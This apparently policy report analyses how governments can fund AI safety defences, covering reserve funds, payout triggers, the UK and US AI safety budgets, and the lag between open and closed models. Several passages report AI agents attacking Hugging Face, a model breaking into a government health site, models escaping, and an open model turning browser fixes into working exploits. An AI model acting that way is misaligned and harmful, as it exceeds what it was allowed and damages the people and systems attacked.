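A multi-year fund lets an agency sign a contract when the work is ready rather than when the budget year begins, but the fund still needs legal authority to spend. The US government's Technology Modernization Fund, which pays to replace old computer systems, depends on the current stopgap law for permission to keep investing money it already has. If that permission lapses, agencies could have the money and a willing supplier but be unable to start work.

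Legislatures can go further by appropriating money years in advance. Britain's Naval Defence Act of 1889 committed money for about five years, and Project BioShield did so for ten. After the attacks of 2001, drug companies saw little commercial reason to develop treatments for anthrax or smallpox. Congress therefore gave BioShield $5.593 billion for fiscal 2004 to 2013 to buy medicines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks.

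Before any of the money could be spent, the Department of Homeland Security had to decide that a germ or chemical was a serious threat to the country, the health department then had to choose a product and negotiate a contract, and the White House had to approve the spending. President Bush gave the White House's job to his budget office in October 2004, according to *Project BioShield Funding*, a government summary. The summary adds that the health department could commit at most $3.4 billion in the first five years, which kept some money for products that did not exist yet.

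The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* reports that the health department committed $3.3 billion under contracts for 12 products, or about $330 million a year instead of the expected $560 million. Congress cancelled or moved the other $2.291 billion, 41% of the total.

Only $25 million of this money was cancelled outright. About $1.8 billion went to developing similar medicines to the point where BioShield could buy them, $304 million went to basic research, and $137 million went to preparations for pandemic flu. If few products were ready to buy, paying for earlier development may have been the better use, but moving the money made the fund less dependable for companies that had counted on a large buyer.

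When the ten years ended, Congress went back to annual funding and provided $255 million for fiscal 2014, less than half the annual average the law allowed. Developers told Congress that a long commitment made it easier to raise capital. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Pentagon and NASA manage complicated purchases with annual funding, and that a longer advance appropriation gives later Congresses more chances to divert the money. It suggests that a two- or three-year commitment might balance these considerations.

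### Promising to buy

A company deciding whether to develop a defence considers how likely it is to be paid. Suppose a filter costs $20 million to develop and has an even chance of working, and the ministry promises the company a profit of $60 million on the sale, before development costs, if it works. The expected profit on the sale is $30 million, which exceeds the development cost, so the company goes ahead. If the company thinks there is only a 60% chance that the ministry will still have the money, the expected profit falls to $18 million and it declines. The ministry would have to promise almost $67 million to persuade it to go ahead. A ministry can therefore buy the same filter for less if the legislature has already approved the money.

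BioShield's contracts fixed a price and quantity up to eight years before delivery, a limit later raised to ten. The government could pay up to half the price early, as the supplier met milestones. In November 2004 the health department promised VaxGen $879 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, to be delivered within three years. After VaxGen missed a milestone, the government ended the contract in December 2006.

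The government lost only about $2 million, but also two years. It spent $700 million on 29 million doses of an older vaccine, or about $24 a dose, compared with less than $12 under the VaxGen contract. A guarantee that pays only for success protects the budget better than it protects the public, so a government also needs more than one supplier.

Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, backed six Covid-19 vaccines of three types. It had about $10 billion at first and eventually spent closer to $18 billion. If each vaccine had a 40% chance of success and their results were unrelated, backing six instead of one would raise the chance of at least one success from 40% to 95%. The true gain was smaller because vaccines of the same type tend to share weaknesses. American regulators authorised two of the six in December 2020, a third in February 2021 and a fourth in July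 2022, but never authorised the other two.

The programme also paid for manufacturing before the trials ended, like buying the scanner in the earlier example before knowing whether the threat was serious. The government risked wasting money on vaccines that failed, but a delay of several months in 2020 would have done far more harm.

Operation Warp Speed got its money quickly because Congress had already passed large emergency laws. Even so, officials took about $10 billion of it from a fund meant for hospitals and other healthcare providers, the health news site STAT reported in 2021. The money for giving injections came later. State health officials had asked for about $8.4 billion but had received only around $340 million before Congress approved more in the last days of December 2020. By then the government had delivered over 12 million doses, but only about 3 million people had received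 one. The hospital ministry could make the same mistake by buying filters for hospitals that have nobody to install them.

### Reserves that wait for a trigger

Britain's Treasury can pay for urgent services from a Contingencies Fund before Parliament has voted the money, and the department that receives the money repays the fund after the vote. The fund is normally limited to 2% of the previous year's approved spending, but Parliament raised the limit to 50% for 2020–21. Ministers decide when to use the fund. A trigger replaces some of that judgment with a rule, so that money can be released even if ministers hesitate or disagree.

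The World Bank tried this after Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. In 2017 its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility sold $320 million of bonds, and related contracts brought the cover to $425 million. Investors received high interest but would lose some or all of their money to poor countries if an outbreak met certain conditions. A coronavirus outbreak had to be at least twelve weeks old and still growing. It also had to have killed at least 250 people in eligible countries, including at least 20 in each of two countries.

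Covid-19 met the bonds' payout conditions in mid-April 2020, eleven weeks after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. More than 130,000 people had died by then. The bonds released about $196 million to 64 of the world's poorest countries.

The rule had already worked badly in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where an Ebola outbreak that began in 2018 killed nearly 2,300 people. The bonds paid nothing because too few people had died in a second country. A separate cash fund, which a committee could release at its discretion, paid about $60 million. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the bonds were designed to fail. The Bank dropped its plans for a second version and let the facility end in 2021.

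Strict conditions did make the bonds cheaper, because investors demand more interest when they are more likely to lose their money. The conditions also excluded small outbreaks that a country could handle itself. But a twelve-week wait is a poor way to do that, because an outbreak that doubles every two weeks grows 64-fold in that time, and money helps most early on. The Bank would probably have done better to release a smaller sum on weaker evidence.

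### Asking after the event

Emergency supplementals can pass very quickly. Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005, and President Bush signed a law providing $10.5 billion four days later. In 2020 the White House asked for $2.5 billion to fight Covid-19 on 24 February, and President Trump signed a law providing $8.3 billion on 6 March.

On 22 February 2016, President Obama asked Congress for about $1.9 billion to fight the Zika virus. Congress approved $1.1 billion at the end of September, after most of the summer's mosquitoes had gone. Members had argued about several conditions on the money, including whether Planned Parenthood clinics could receive any of it. While they waited, officials took nearly $600 million from other programmes, mostly from the fight against Ebola.

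The hospital ministry needs six months to build the filters and would have twelve months of warning. An eleven-day approval would leave more than five months to spare, but a seven-month delay like the one for Zika would make the filters a month late. The official can't tell in advance how long approval will take, and legislators may act more slowly on a technical report about AI than on pictures of a flooded city.

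Even a visible failure may not get money approved quickly. In November 2026, after a technical fault grounded flights across the United States, the transport secretary asked Congress for $50.1 billion to overhaul air traffic control. Members of both parties were sceptical, and several demanded a detailed briefing on the cause before they would approve anything, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). Their caution was reasonable for such a large sum. A smaller request for urgent repairs, separate from the overhaul, might have been approved faster.

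### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for an explanation in American elections of why governments so often pay for repair after a disaster if preparation is cheaper. They matched presidential results from 1988 to 2004 in 3,141 counties with federal spending on natural disasters. Relief was mostly direct payments, for example to farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness included flood protection, firefighter training and plans for earthquakes. The method compares each county with itself over time and allows for national swings, so a county that always votes for one party doesn't distort the result.

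Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but, on average, not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle, and about $15 in total. Even a government that cared only about damage before the next election should therefore have spent more on preparedness, but doing so would not have gained it votes.

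Voters may reward relief spending more than prevention for several reasons. A relief payment arrives in a named person's bank account, while a flood wall protects everyone and people hardly notice it. The wall's benefit may come after the president has left office, and voters can't see how bad a flood would have been without it.

One problem with the study is that presidents choose where the money goes. Healy and Malhotra cite earlier research that attributed nearly half of federal disaster relief payments to politics rather than need. If presidents send relief to counties where they already expect to gain, the relief will look more effective at winning votes than it is. Some of the study's calculations adjust for the previous election's result, but that can't account for everything a campaign knows about where it will gain votes.

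Other researchers doubt that voters are so short-sighted. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 paper by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, voters value preparedness more than legislators assume. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, who found that people opposed preparedness spending because they lacked information about its benefits rather than because they had never lived through a disaster.

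These findings are compatible, since people may support preparedness when somebody explains it and still not think of it when they vote. If so, a minister can win support for a reserve by publishing what it has bought and what damage that prevented. The $15 figure is less useful in a request for AI defences because it is an average for floods, fires and storms, which people have studied for decades. The next dollar also usually does less good than the average one.

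### Keeping a reserve usable

Legislators are tempted to take money from a reserve because voters hardly notice it and nobody can prove that the country will need it. One legislature can't stop the next from changing the law, but it can make a withdrawal harder to hide. It can put the money in a separate account, require a recorded vote to move any of it, and make any programme that borrows from it repay the money by a fixed date. It can also name acceptable uses in quiet years. For example, it could allow unused filter money to pay for testing hospital networks, so that legislators could spend it and still protect hospitals.

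The opposite risk is that a minister will spend the reserve on projects the legislature would have refused. Requiring more people to approve each payment reduces this risk but delays the money. It is usually better to check large payments beforehand and small ones afterwards. For example, the minister might release up to $5 million without prior approval and report it within 30 days, while anything larger would need the finance ministry's agreement within ten days. A 2013 law let the American health secretary move up to $1.4 billion from BioShield purchases to development, but required the secretary to notify Congress of each transfer and report every year how much was left.

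Keeping money available need not cost much, because a government can approve the spending now and borrow only when the trigger is met. If it does hold $60 million in cash, and pays one percentage point more on its debt than it earns on the cash, the reserve costs $600,000 a year. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the ministry will need the money, and that having it six months sooner would then prevent $30 million of harm. The expected benefit is $3 million a year. The more serious cost arises when the whole $60 million counts against a spending limit, because that leaves $60 million less for other programmes.

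Idle factories and stockpiles deteriorate. From 2012, the American government paid Emergent BioSolutions to keep a Baltimore plant ready for a pandemic. When the plant began making Covid-19 vaccines, contamination ruined enough of one vaccine for about 15 million doses. BioShield bought millions of doses of a smallpox vaccine that works against mpox, but when mpox spread in 2022, most of the American stock had expired. A reserve therefore needs yearly funding for replacements and realistic exercises.

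### Drafting a trigger

A trigger can release money for a threat that never comes, or fail to release it for one that does. The official should compare the costs of these two errors. Suppose hospitals abroad report a new kind of attack, and one in four such reports is followed by an attack at home. If releasing $5 million at once would prevent $30 million of harm from an attack, the expected benefit is $7.5 million. This is more than the $5 million spent, so the trigger should respond to the reports, even though three in four payments will turn out to be unnecessary. Legislators are less likely to abolish the reserve after a false alarm if this reasoning has been explained to them beforehand.

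Before she sends a trigger to the legislature, whether it depends on attacks, accidents or measurements of AI systems, she can check the draft against this list:

1. Name one event or measurement, who publishes it, and what happens if they stop publishing or revise the figure.
2. Add up the days needed to confirm the event, release the money, sign contracts and install the defence. If the total is longer than the time likely to remain before serious harm, choose an earlier sign.
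3. Try the rule on past cases, including some that almost became disasters. A rule that would have missed the last serious attack needs changing.
4. Release a small sum on weak evidence and the rest on stronger evidence. Avoid fixed waiting periods for threats that grow quickly.
5. Give one named office the job of certifying the trigger, with a deadline in days. If it misses the deadline, the first payment should go out automatically.
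6. Keep the decision away from anyone who gains or loses by it. A hospital that receives money for every attack it reports has a reason to report too many, and a minister who fears embarrassment may report too few.
7. Let officials release part of the money when a threat is obvious but doesn't fit the rule, as Ebola in Congo did not.
8. Agree prices and contract terms with suppliers beforehand, and include money for the people who will install and run what they deliver.
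9. Say who audits each payment and what becomes of money that nobody has used.
10. Review the rule at least once a year, and immediately after any attack that it failed to catch.

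## What governments spend on AI safety and security

A finance minister will probably ask what other governments spend on AI safety before agreeing to this kind of reserve. Many figures are available from 2026, but they cover different activities over different numbers of years, and some are only proposals.

### What counts

AI safety and security spending can reasonably include testing models for dangerous abilities, research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), defence against AI-assisted cyberattacks, protection against diseases that AI might help somebody create, and teams that respond when an AI system causes harm. It should exclude programmes that encourage people to use AI and subsidies for AI companies. One rough test is whether the government would still want to pay if its country had no AI industry. Britain, for example, would still need to know whether foreign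 models can break into its hospitals' computer systems, but it would have no British AI firms to invest in.

Leaving out money for industry makes the spending total much smaller. In the Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years, the British government gave £2 billion to its national AI plan. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that £240 million of this (12%) was for the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. Up to £500 million was for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British AI companies.

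Some programmes fund both security and industry. Britain's National Cyber Shield, a planned network of AI agents that defend computers, will cost £60 million in its first phase, but £25 million of that is a fund for British AI and security firms. In December 2025 the US standards institute, NIST, announced $20 million for two AI centres, according to Mondaq's *NIST Expands Federal AI Capacity; Florida Proposes AI Bill Of Rights*. One centre is meant to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks and the other to make factories more productive, so only part of the $20 million is safety spending.

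Ordinary cyber defence is harder to classify, because much of it, like the offline backups, is useful with or without AI. If the official counted every backup and firewall, most of her total would be for programmes that began long before anybody worried about AI. It is better to count a cyber programme only if the government has linked it to AI.

### The British and American figures

| Programme | Amount | Years covered | Status |
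|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI's existing budget | £66m a year | Current financial year in mid-2026 | In place |
| UK: AISI, extra money | £120m | Not given | October 2026 Budget |
| UK: National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Not given | October 2026 Budget |
| UK: vulnerability centre (NERV) | £70m | Not given | October 2026 Budget |
| UK: National Cyber Shield | £60m | First phase, no dates given | October 2026 Budget |
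| UK: National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Not given | October 2026 Budget |
| US: CAISI, from Congress | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2026 | In place |
| US: CAISI, loan | $10m | Fiscal 2025 and 2026 together | In place |
| US: CAISI, White House request | $28m | Fiscal 2027 | Requested |
| US: CAISI, House bill H.R. 9363 | $20m a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Passed by a committee |

The British figures are hard to use because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for any of the safety items, though it says that £23 million for research on the economic effects of AI will last three years. AISI's extra £120 million would nearly triple its annual budget, from £66 million to £186 million, if it is for a single year, but would raise it by about 60%, to £106 million, if it is spread evenly over three.

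The £66 million comes from the AI Security Institute's website and is roughly consistent with the £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review. That review set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four, so the £240 million comes to between £60 million and £80 million a year. Adding the two figures would count much of the same money twice.

AISI also has resources outside its budget. It has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and companies let it test models before release. The new biosecurity laboratory, which accounts for £100 million of the £165 million initiative, will receive up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These credits are not public spending, and they probably cost the companies less than £200 million to provide. They also leave the laboratory dependent on two companies whose models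 may add to the danger it was set up to reduce.

### Why the British totals differ

In October, different people put the British package at £415 million, more than £600 million and more than £700 million. All three totals are correct, but they include different items.

The £415 million covers AISI, biosecurity, the vulnerability centre and the Cyber Shield. The Treasury's announcement also lists £138 million for British AI companies and chip design, and £68 million for local partnerships, a prize and the economic research. These bring the total to £621 million, which is consistent with the "£600m+" reported in ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). A longer list in *Budget Bytes* (2026), published after the Budget by the trade body techUK, adds a £60 million fund for AI projects across government and another £20 million for buying products from British firms, which makes £701 million. Of the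 three totals, £415 million is therefore the best starting point for comparing safety budgets.

None of these totals includes the National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Professional Security (2026) reports that the Budget gives it £40 million. If this money is separate, the safety total is £455 million, or £430 million without the Cyber Shield's fund for British firms. Professional Security also mentions £154 million to strengthen cyber defences. The vulnerability centre and the Cyber Shield together cost £130 million, so the £154 million probably includes them. Adding it to the £455 million would then count them twice.

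Even if the government spent all £455 million in one year, it would come to about 0.015% of British GDP, far below the 1% that Charles Jones thinks the United States should spend. Most of the money will go to national bodies, but a hospital still has to install the fixes that a national centre recommends, and somebody has to pay for that work. James Mackay, who runs the security training firm MetaCompliance and so has a commercial interest in the subject, told Professional Security that many attacks start with human error and that employers should train their staff.

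### How much the American centre needs

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does much the same work for the US government as AISI does for the British. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. MeriTalk reported that Congress set this amount as the maximum CAISI could receive from the $55 million for AI research at NIST, its parent body. A $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million a year.

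On that basis, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* calculated in July 2026 that AISI had almost six times as much money as CAISI. This is fairer than comparing CAISI's $10 million with the whole British package, because other American agencies pay for cyber defence, biosecurity and research. Without the loan, AISI had about nine times as much as CAISI.

Congress kept CAISI's budget flat despite a request for more money. In March 2024 NIST asked for another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, according to a letter from Public Knowledge (2025), an advocacy group, and its allies. Congress never passed regular spending bills for the year the request covered, and instead extended the 2024 arrangements until the end of September 2025.

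For fiscal 2027 the White House has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to slides by NIST (2026). The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November 2026 summary of its draft bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for CAISI.

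H.R. 9363, the House bill, would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill each year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. He said it was not yet possible to know how much CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's sources gave a different reason, saying a House rule limited the bill to $20 million. The bill, published by the House Science Committee (2026), provides for a study to recommend a level of funding.

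The most detailed public estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. It listed the jobs that the Trump administration's AI plan gives CAISI, asked testing organisations how many people each would take, and compared the answers with staffing at bodies such as AISI. A technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year in all, of which $195,200 is salary. The four main jobs come to $52 million:

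- $24.6 million for developing tests and standards
- $13.7 million for running the tests and following AI progress
- $10.2 million for sharing results and working with companies and other countries
- $3.5 million for bringing AI experts into government

Computing, contractors, managers and support staff bring the total to as much as $84 million. A limited version that ran only basic tests would cost $26 million. The White House request would roughly cover the limited version, and the House bill would provide slightly too little for it.

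The estimate could be too low because the Institute for Progress expects tests to run for many years before they need major changes, which would let CAISI hire engineers early and later move them to other work. That seems optimistic when models improve every few months. Once every new model passes a test, the test no longer shows which are more dangerous, and someone has to write a harder one. If the $24.6 million bought tests that lasted two years instead of six, CAISI would have to pay for that work three times as often.

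The think tank also says that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. This looks too high. AISI's £66 million is about 0.005% of Britain's annual public spending of about £1.3 trillion. The same share of US federal spending, at about $7 trillion, is roughly $350 million. Neither figure is a good target, because testing a model doesn't cost more in a country whose government spends more on other things.

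CAISI may struggle to spend a sudden increase in funding. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July that the centre could use more resources, but that the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies. An extra $74 million, if it all went on staff at $350,000 each, would pay for about 210 people. AISI, with its much larger budget, had a little over 100 technical staff in mid-2026.

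More money would not give CAISI more authority either. Transformer reports that the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June, and that it had little influence on the decisions to restrict two of Anthropic's models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for recent models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI cannot regulate companies, so its larger budget may explain part of that difference, but so may its closer links to ministers and the intelligence services.

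### Other governments and shared research

Other governments have announced smaller sums. Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. Australia announced A$29.9 million for its own institute in late 2025. That year the European Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing the risks of advanced models, in addition to the cost of the staff who enforce its AI law. Japan put its institute, founded in 2024, inside a public agency that also handles ordinary computer security, so the institute's cost is hard to separate. These figures date from the start of the programmes, and governments may have changed them since.

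Some governments share, on a small scale, the cost of research that benefits them all. The AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, which awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000 each (AISI, *The Alignment Project*). The Canadian and Australian institutes are among the funders.

Only part of the £27 million is public money, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several charities also support the project. AISI's share may also come out of its £66 million a year, so officials should not add the £27 million to the British total. The project is unlikely to run a similar round in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who need several years of funding can't rely on a programme that may skip a year.

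### Comparison with the technology companies

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures that the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results and Tom's Hardware reported. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. The original total comes to about $83 million an hour. At that rate, the four companies would spend the equivalent of CAISI's yearly appropriation in about seven minutes, the $84 million that the Institute for Progress recommends in about an hour, and the £455 million British package (at $1.33 to the pound) in a little over seven hours.

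This kind of comparison doesn't show that safety budgets are too small, though people often use it to argue that and they may be right. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power supplies that last for years, and the companies also use them for search, advertising, video and ordinary cloud services. The $725 billion leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing power, and the government figures leave out what all these companies spend on safety themselves.

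The cost of protection also need not rise in proportion to the cost of the technology. A company might spend $10 billion on a data centre instead of $5 billion and train a more capable model there. A team that checks whether the model can break into hospital networks might need more computing power and a few more people, but probably not twice the budget. The Institute for Progress makes a similar comparison with military spending, saying that $84 million would buy one F-35 fighter. This shows that the United States can afford the money, but not whether CAISI is worth that much, or ten times as much.

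AI companies want the same chips and engineers as government testers, and can pay much more for them. If the companies bid up an engineer's full cost from $350,000 to $500,000, a $28 million budget will pay for 56 engineers instead of 80. A safety budget that stays flat while the industry grows, as CAISI's did for three years, therefore probably buys less each year.

### Whether governments were reacting to incidents

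On 11–13 July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had broken into an Australian government health statistics website. A few days before the British Budget, flaws in PHP took 32 UK government services offline, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. The British government published its AI package on 24 October and the full Budget on 28 October. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* presented these incidents as background to the funding.

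Some of the government's plans predate the attack on Hugging Face, though the order of events makes the spending look like a reaction to it. In April the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a new cyber plan and warned that AI was finding flaws faster than people could fix them, as Futurescot reported from a conference in Glasgow. The National Cyber Security Centre first announced the Cyber Shield in May, according to ITPro. On 7 July, four days before the attack began, the government announced a plan for using AI agents in cyber defence, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026). The attack may still have persuaded the Treasury to pay more for these plans.

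The PHP flaws are also an unlikely cause. They became public on 20 October, only four days before the government published its package, and a Treasury usually needs longer than that to design a £70 million centre. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that by 12 October two pilot programmes had already helped find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems. A national centre for this work would be a natural next step even without the PHP flaws. The shutdowns may still have made the centre easier to defend in Parliament.

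The £40 million unit for rogue agents is the spending most closely linked to the year's incidents. It is meant to deal with the kind of incident that happened at Hugging Face and in Australia, and by 12 October ministers were talking about preparing for serious incidents with autonomous AI. The £165 million for biosecurity looks more like front-loaded spending, since the AI incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 were break-ins rather than disease outbreaks. Part of that money will also help against natural diseases, so Covid-19 may have motivated it as much as AI did.

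It is harder to judge how much of AISI's £120 million and the vulnerability centre's £70 million was reactive. AISI was growing before the attack, and testing models is useful whether or not one has recently escaped. But techUK asked for more AISI funding in its submission to the Treasury in September, when everyone involved knew about Hugging Face. Reactive spending would make up £230 million of the £455 million, or about half, if both items were entirely reactive, and £40 million, or about 9%, if neither was reactive at all. Both shares assume that the incidents did not increase the Cyber Shield's £60 million.

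Reacting to the July attack was not a mistake in itself, since the break-in was at a foreign software company and Britain could learn from it with little harm to itself. The government also reacted fairly quickly, with a Budget about three and a half months after the attack, although departments may not receive the money until later.

The main US proposals to expand CAISI predate the attack on Hugging Face, and Congress has not acted on them. The Institute for Progress says the White House prepared its fiscal 2027 request before Anthropic and OpenAI released the models that alarmed officials in the spring. The House committee approved H.R. 9363 on 25 June, and Obernolte offered and withdrew his $100 million amendment at the same meeting. In July he cited the attack as proof that CAISI's work was urgent, and said he expected CAISI to need closer to $100 million a year. In early December, nearly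 five months after the attack, federal agencies were still working under stopgap funding.

The administration could move some money without Congress. The Institute for Progress estimates that about 70% of NIST's $1.1 billion research account, or roughly $770 million, is flexible. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of that flexible money, at the expense of other NIST research. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, which could pay for computers or building the first tests. But CAISI would still need a larger regular budget to pay the salaries of the people it hired each year they stayed.

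## Drawing up an AI safety budget

The official can use other governments' totals to judge the scale of her budget, but not to decide what to buy or when. To decide that, she can first divide the threats and estimate how much warning she will have of each. She then sorts possible purchases by service life and lead time, sets aside a reserve with triggers for spending it, and fixes dates for reviewing all of these decisions.

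### Dividing the threats

How much warning the ministry gets depends mostly on who would do the harm. AI companies keep most of their strongest models closed, so outsiders can use them only through the company, which can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Anyone can download an open model, remove its safeguards and run it without the company watching.

| Threat | Likely warning | What must be ready beforehand |
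|---|---|---|
| Criminals using open models | A few months after a closed model shows the same ability | Trained installers, agreed contracts, a list of each hospital's systems |
| Criminals misusing or stealing a closed model | Possibly none | Offline backups, fast software updates |
| AI agents acting without orders | Possibly none | A response team, paper procedures, contacts at AI companies |
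| Diseases that AI helped somebody create | Unknown | Disease monitoring, protective equipment |

OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after it had happened, so a reserve held until a warning came would have been useless against it. The ministry has to pay for defences against rogue agents and stolen models beforehand, or accept the first loss. Waiting is more likely to work against criminals with open models, because new abilities have so far usually appeared in a closed model first.

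### Adaptation buffers

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare for it.

Training the world's best model costs more every year. But once one company has reached a given level of ability, the cost for others to reach it keeps falling. Toner says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a small nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

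Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from malicious people by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. She agrees that attackers will try and that one success could be catastrophic but, unlike them, doubts that anyone can keep a fixed level of ability out of attackers' hands indefinitely. If she is right, paying for delay gains only limited time. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They urged governments to reduce the harm that a given ability does once it has spread.

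Toner's examples of useful work include teaching infrastructure operators about the attacks they will soon face, putting the best models into defensive software, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers the list only as a sketch. Some of the work, such as developing a universal flu vaccine, would take years, so a government can't expect to finish it in time if it starts only when the buffer opens.

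Governments can lengthen the buffer between evidence of an ability and the harm it could cause, either by delaying the ability's spread or by forecasting it sooner. A middle-sized country has little control over when foreign companies release their models, but it can pay for forecasts. For example, it can help fund trials of how much a model helps a novice make a weapon.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. Somebody might find a technique that suddenly and greatly improves the hacking ability of models people have already downloaded, which would leave no buffer. She is much less hopeful about AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than they are.

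### How long the buffer lasts

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap in hacking ability matters more for hospitals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put it at four to seven months. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it has few of them. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September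 2025.

A newer estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 in October matched the scores that the closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The gap may also widen temporarily after a big advance by the leading models, such as the one AISI saw in April 2026 with two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about another Chinese model. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

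The official should probably plan for four months. If she is wrong and gets seven, her defences will be ready three months early. If she plans for seven and gets four, the hospitals will be exposed for three months.

A yearly budget can't meet either deadline. In the earlier example, approval took 9 to 21 months and installing the filters took another six. That makes 15 to 27 months in all, so the filters would arrive at least eight months late. If a reserve releases the money within a month, the filters can be in place within seven months. That is just in time for the deadline set by the longest gap, but three months too late for the one set by the shortest.

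For some attacks even that is far too slow. *Open-weight models* also reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users, so there was only the time between those two steps to prepare. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* includes a warning that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Money released after such an attack appears will not help, though automatic updates that the ministry paid for earlier might limit the damage.

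Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web. A hospital can also run such a model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone.

### What to pay for first

A defence should come early in the budget if it takes a long time to prepare and will keep most of its value as AI improves. For the hospitals, this means training engineers, listing every system that needs protecting and building somewhere to test new filters. Offline backups take less time to prepare, but they should also be funded early because the hospitals already need them to protect against ordinary criminals.

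A filter against one kind of attack takes months to install and may stop working after the next advance in AI. The ministry should pay for a prototype now and keep most of the final version's funding in reserve.

Staff are the hardest long-lead item to obtain, because money alone doesn't produce them quickly. The Institute for Progress assumed that CAISI's technical staff would earn the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and senior researchers would need special exceptions to earn more. FedScoop reported that Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants skilled people to come for "tours of duty". Suppose an engineer comes for two years and needs the first six months to learn the hospitals' systems. If the ministry hires her when a four-month buffer opens, the buffer will close before she is much use.

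Computing power costs much less than staff. AISI paid roughly $85 in model fees for each long attempt at a simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.6, so ten attempts cost about $850. A technical employee paid $350,000 a year costs about $1,500 per working day. Most of the expense of testing comes from employing people to build the tests and read hundreds of pages of results to see whether a model really succeeded. A middle-sized country may do better to use AISI's published findings and spend its money on people who can protect its hospitals.

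### Measurements that could release the reserve

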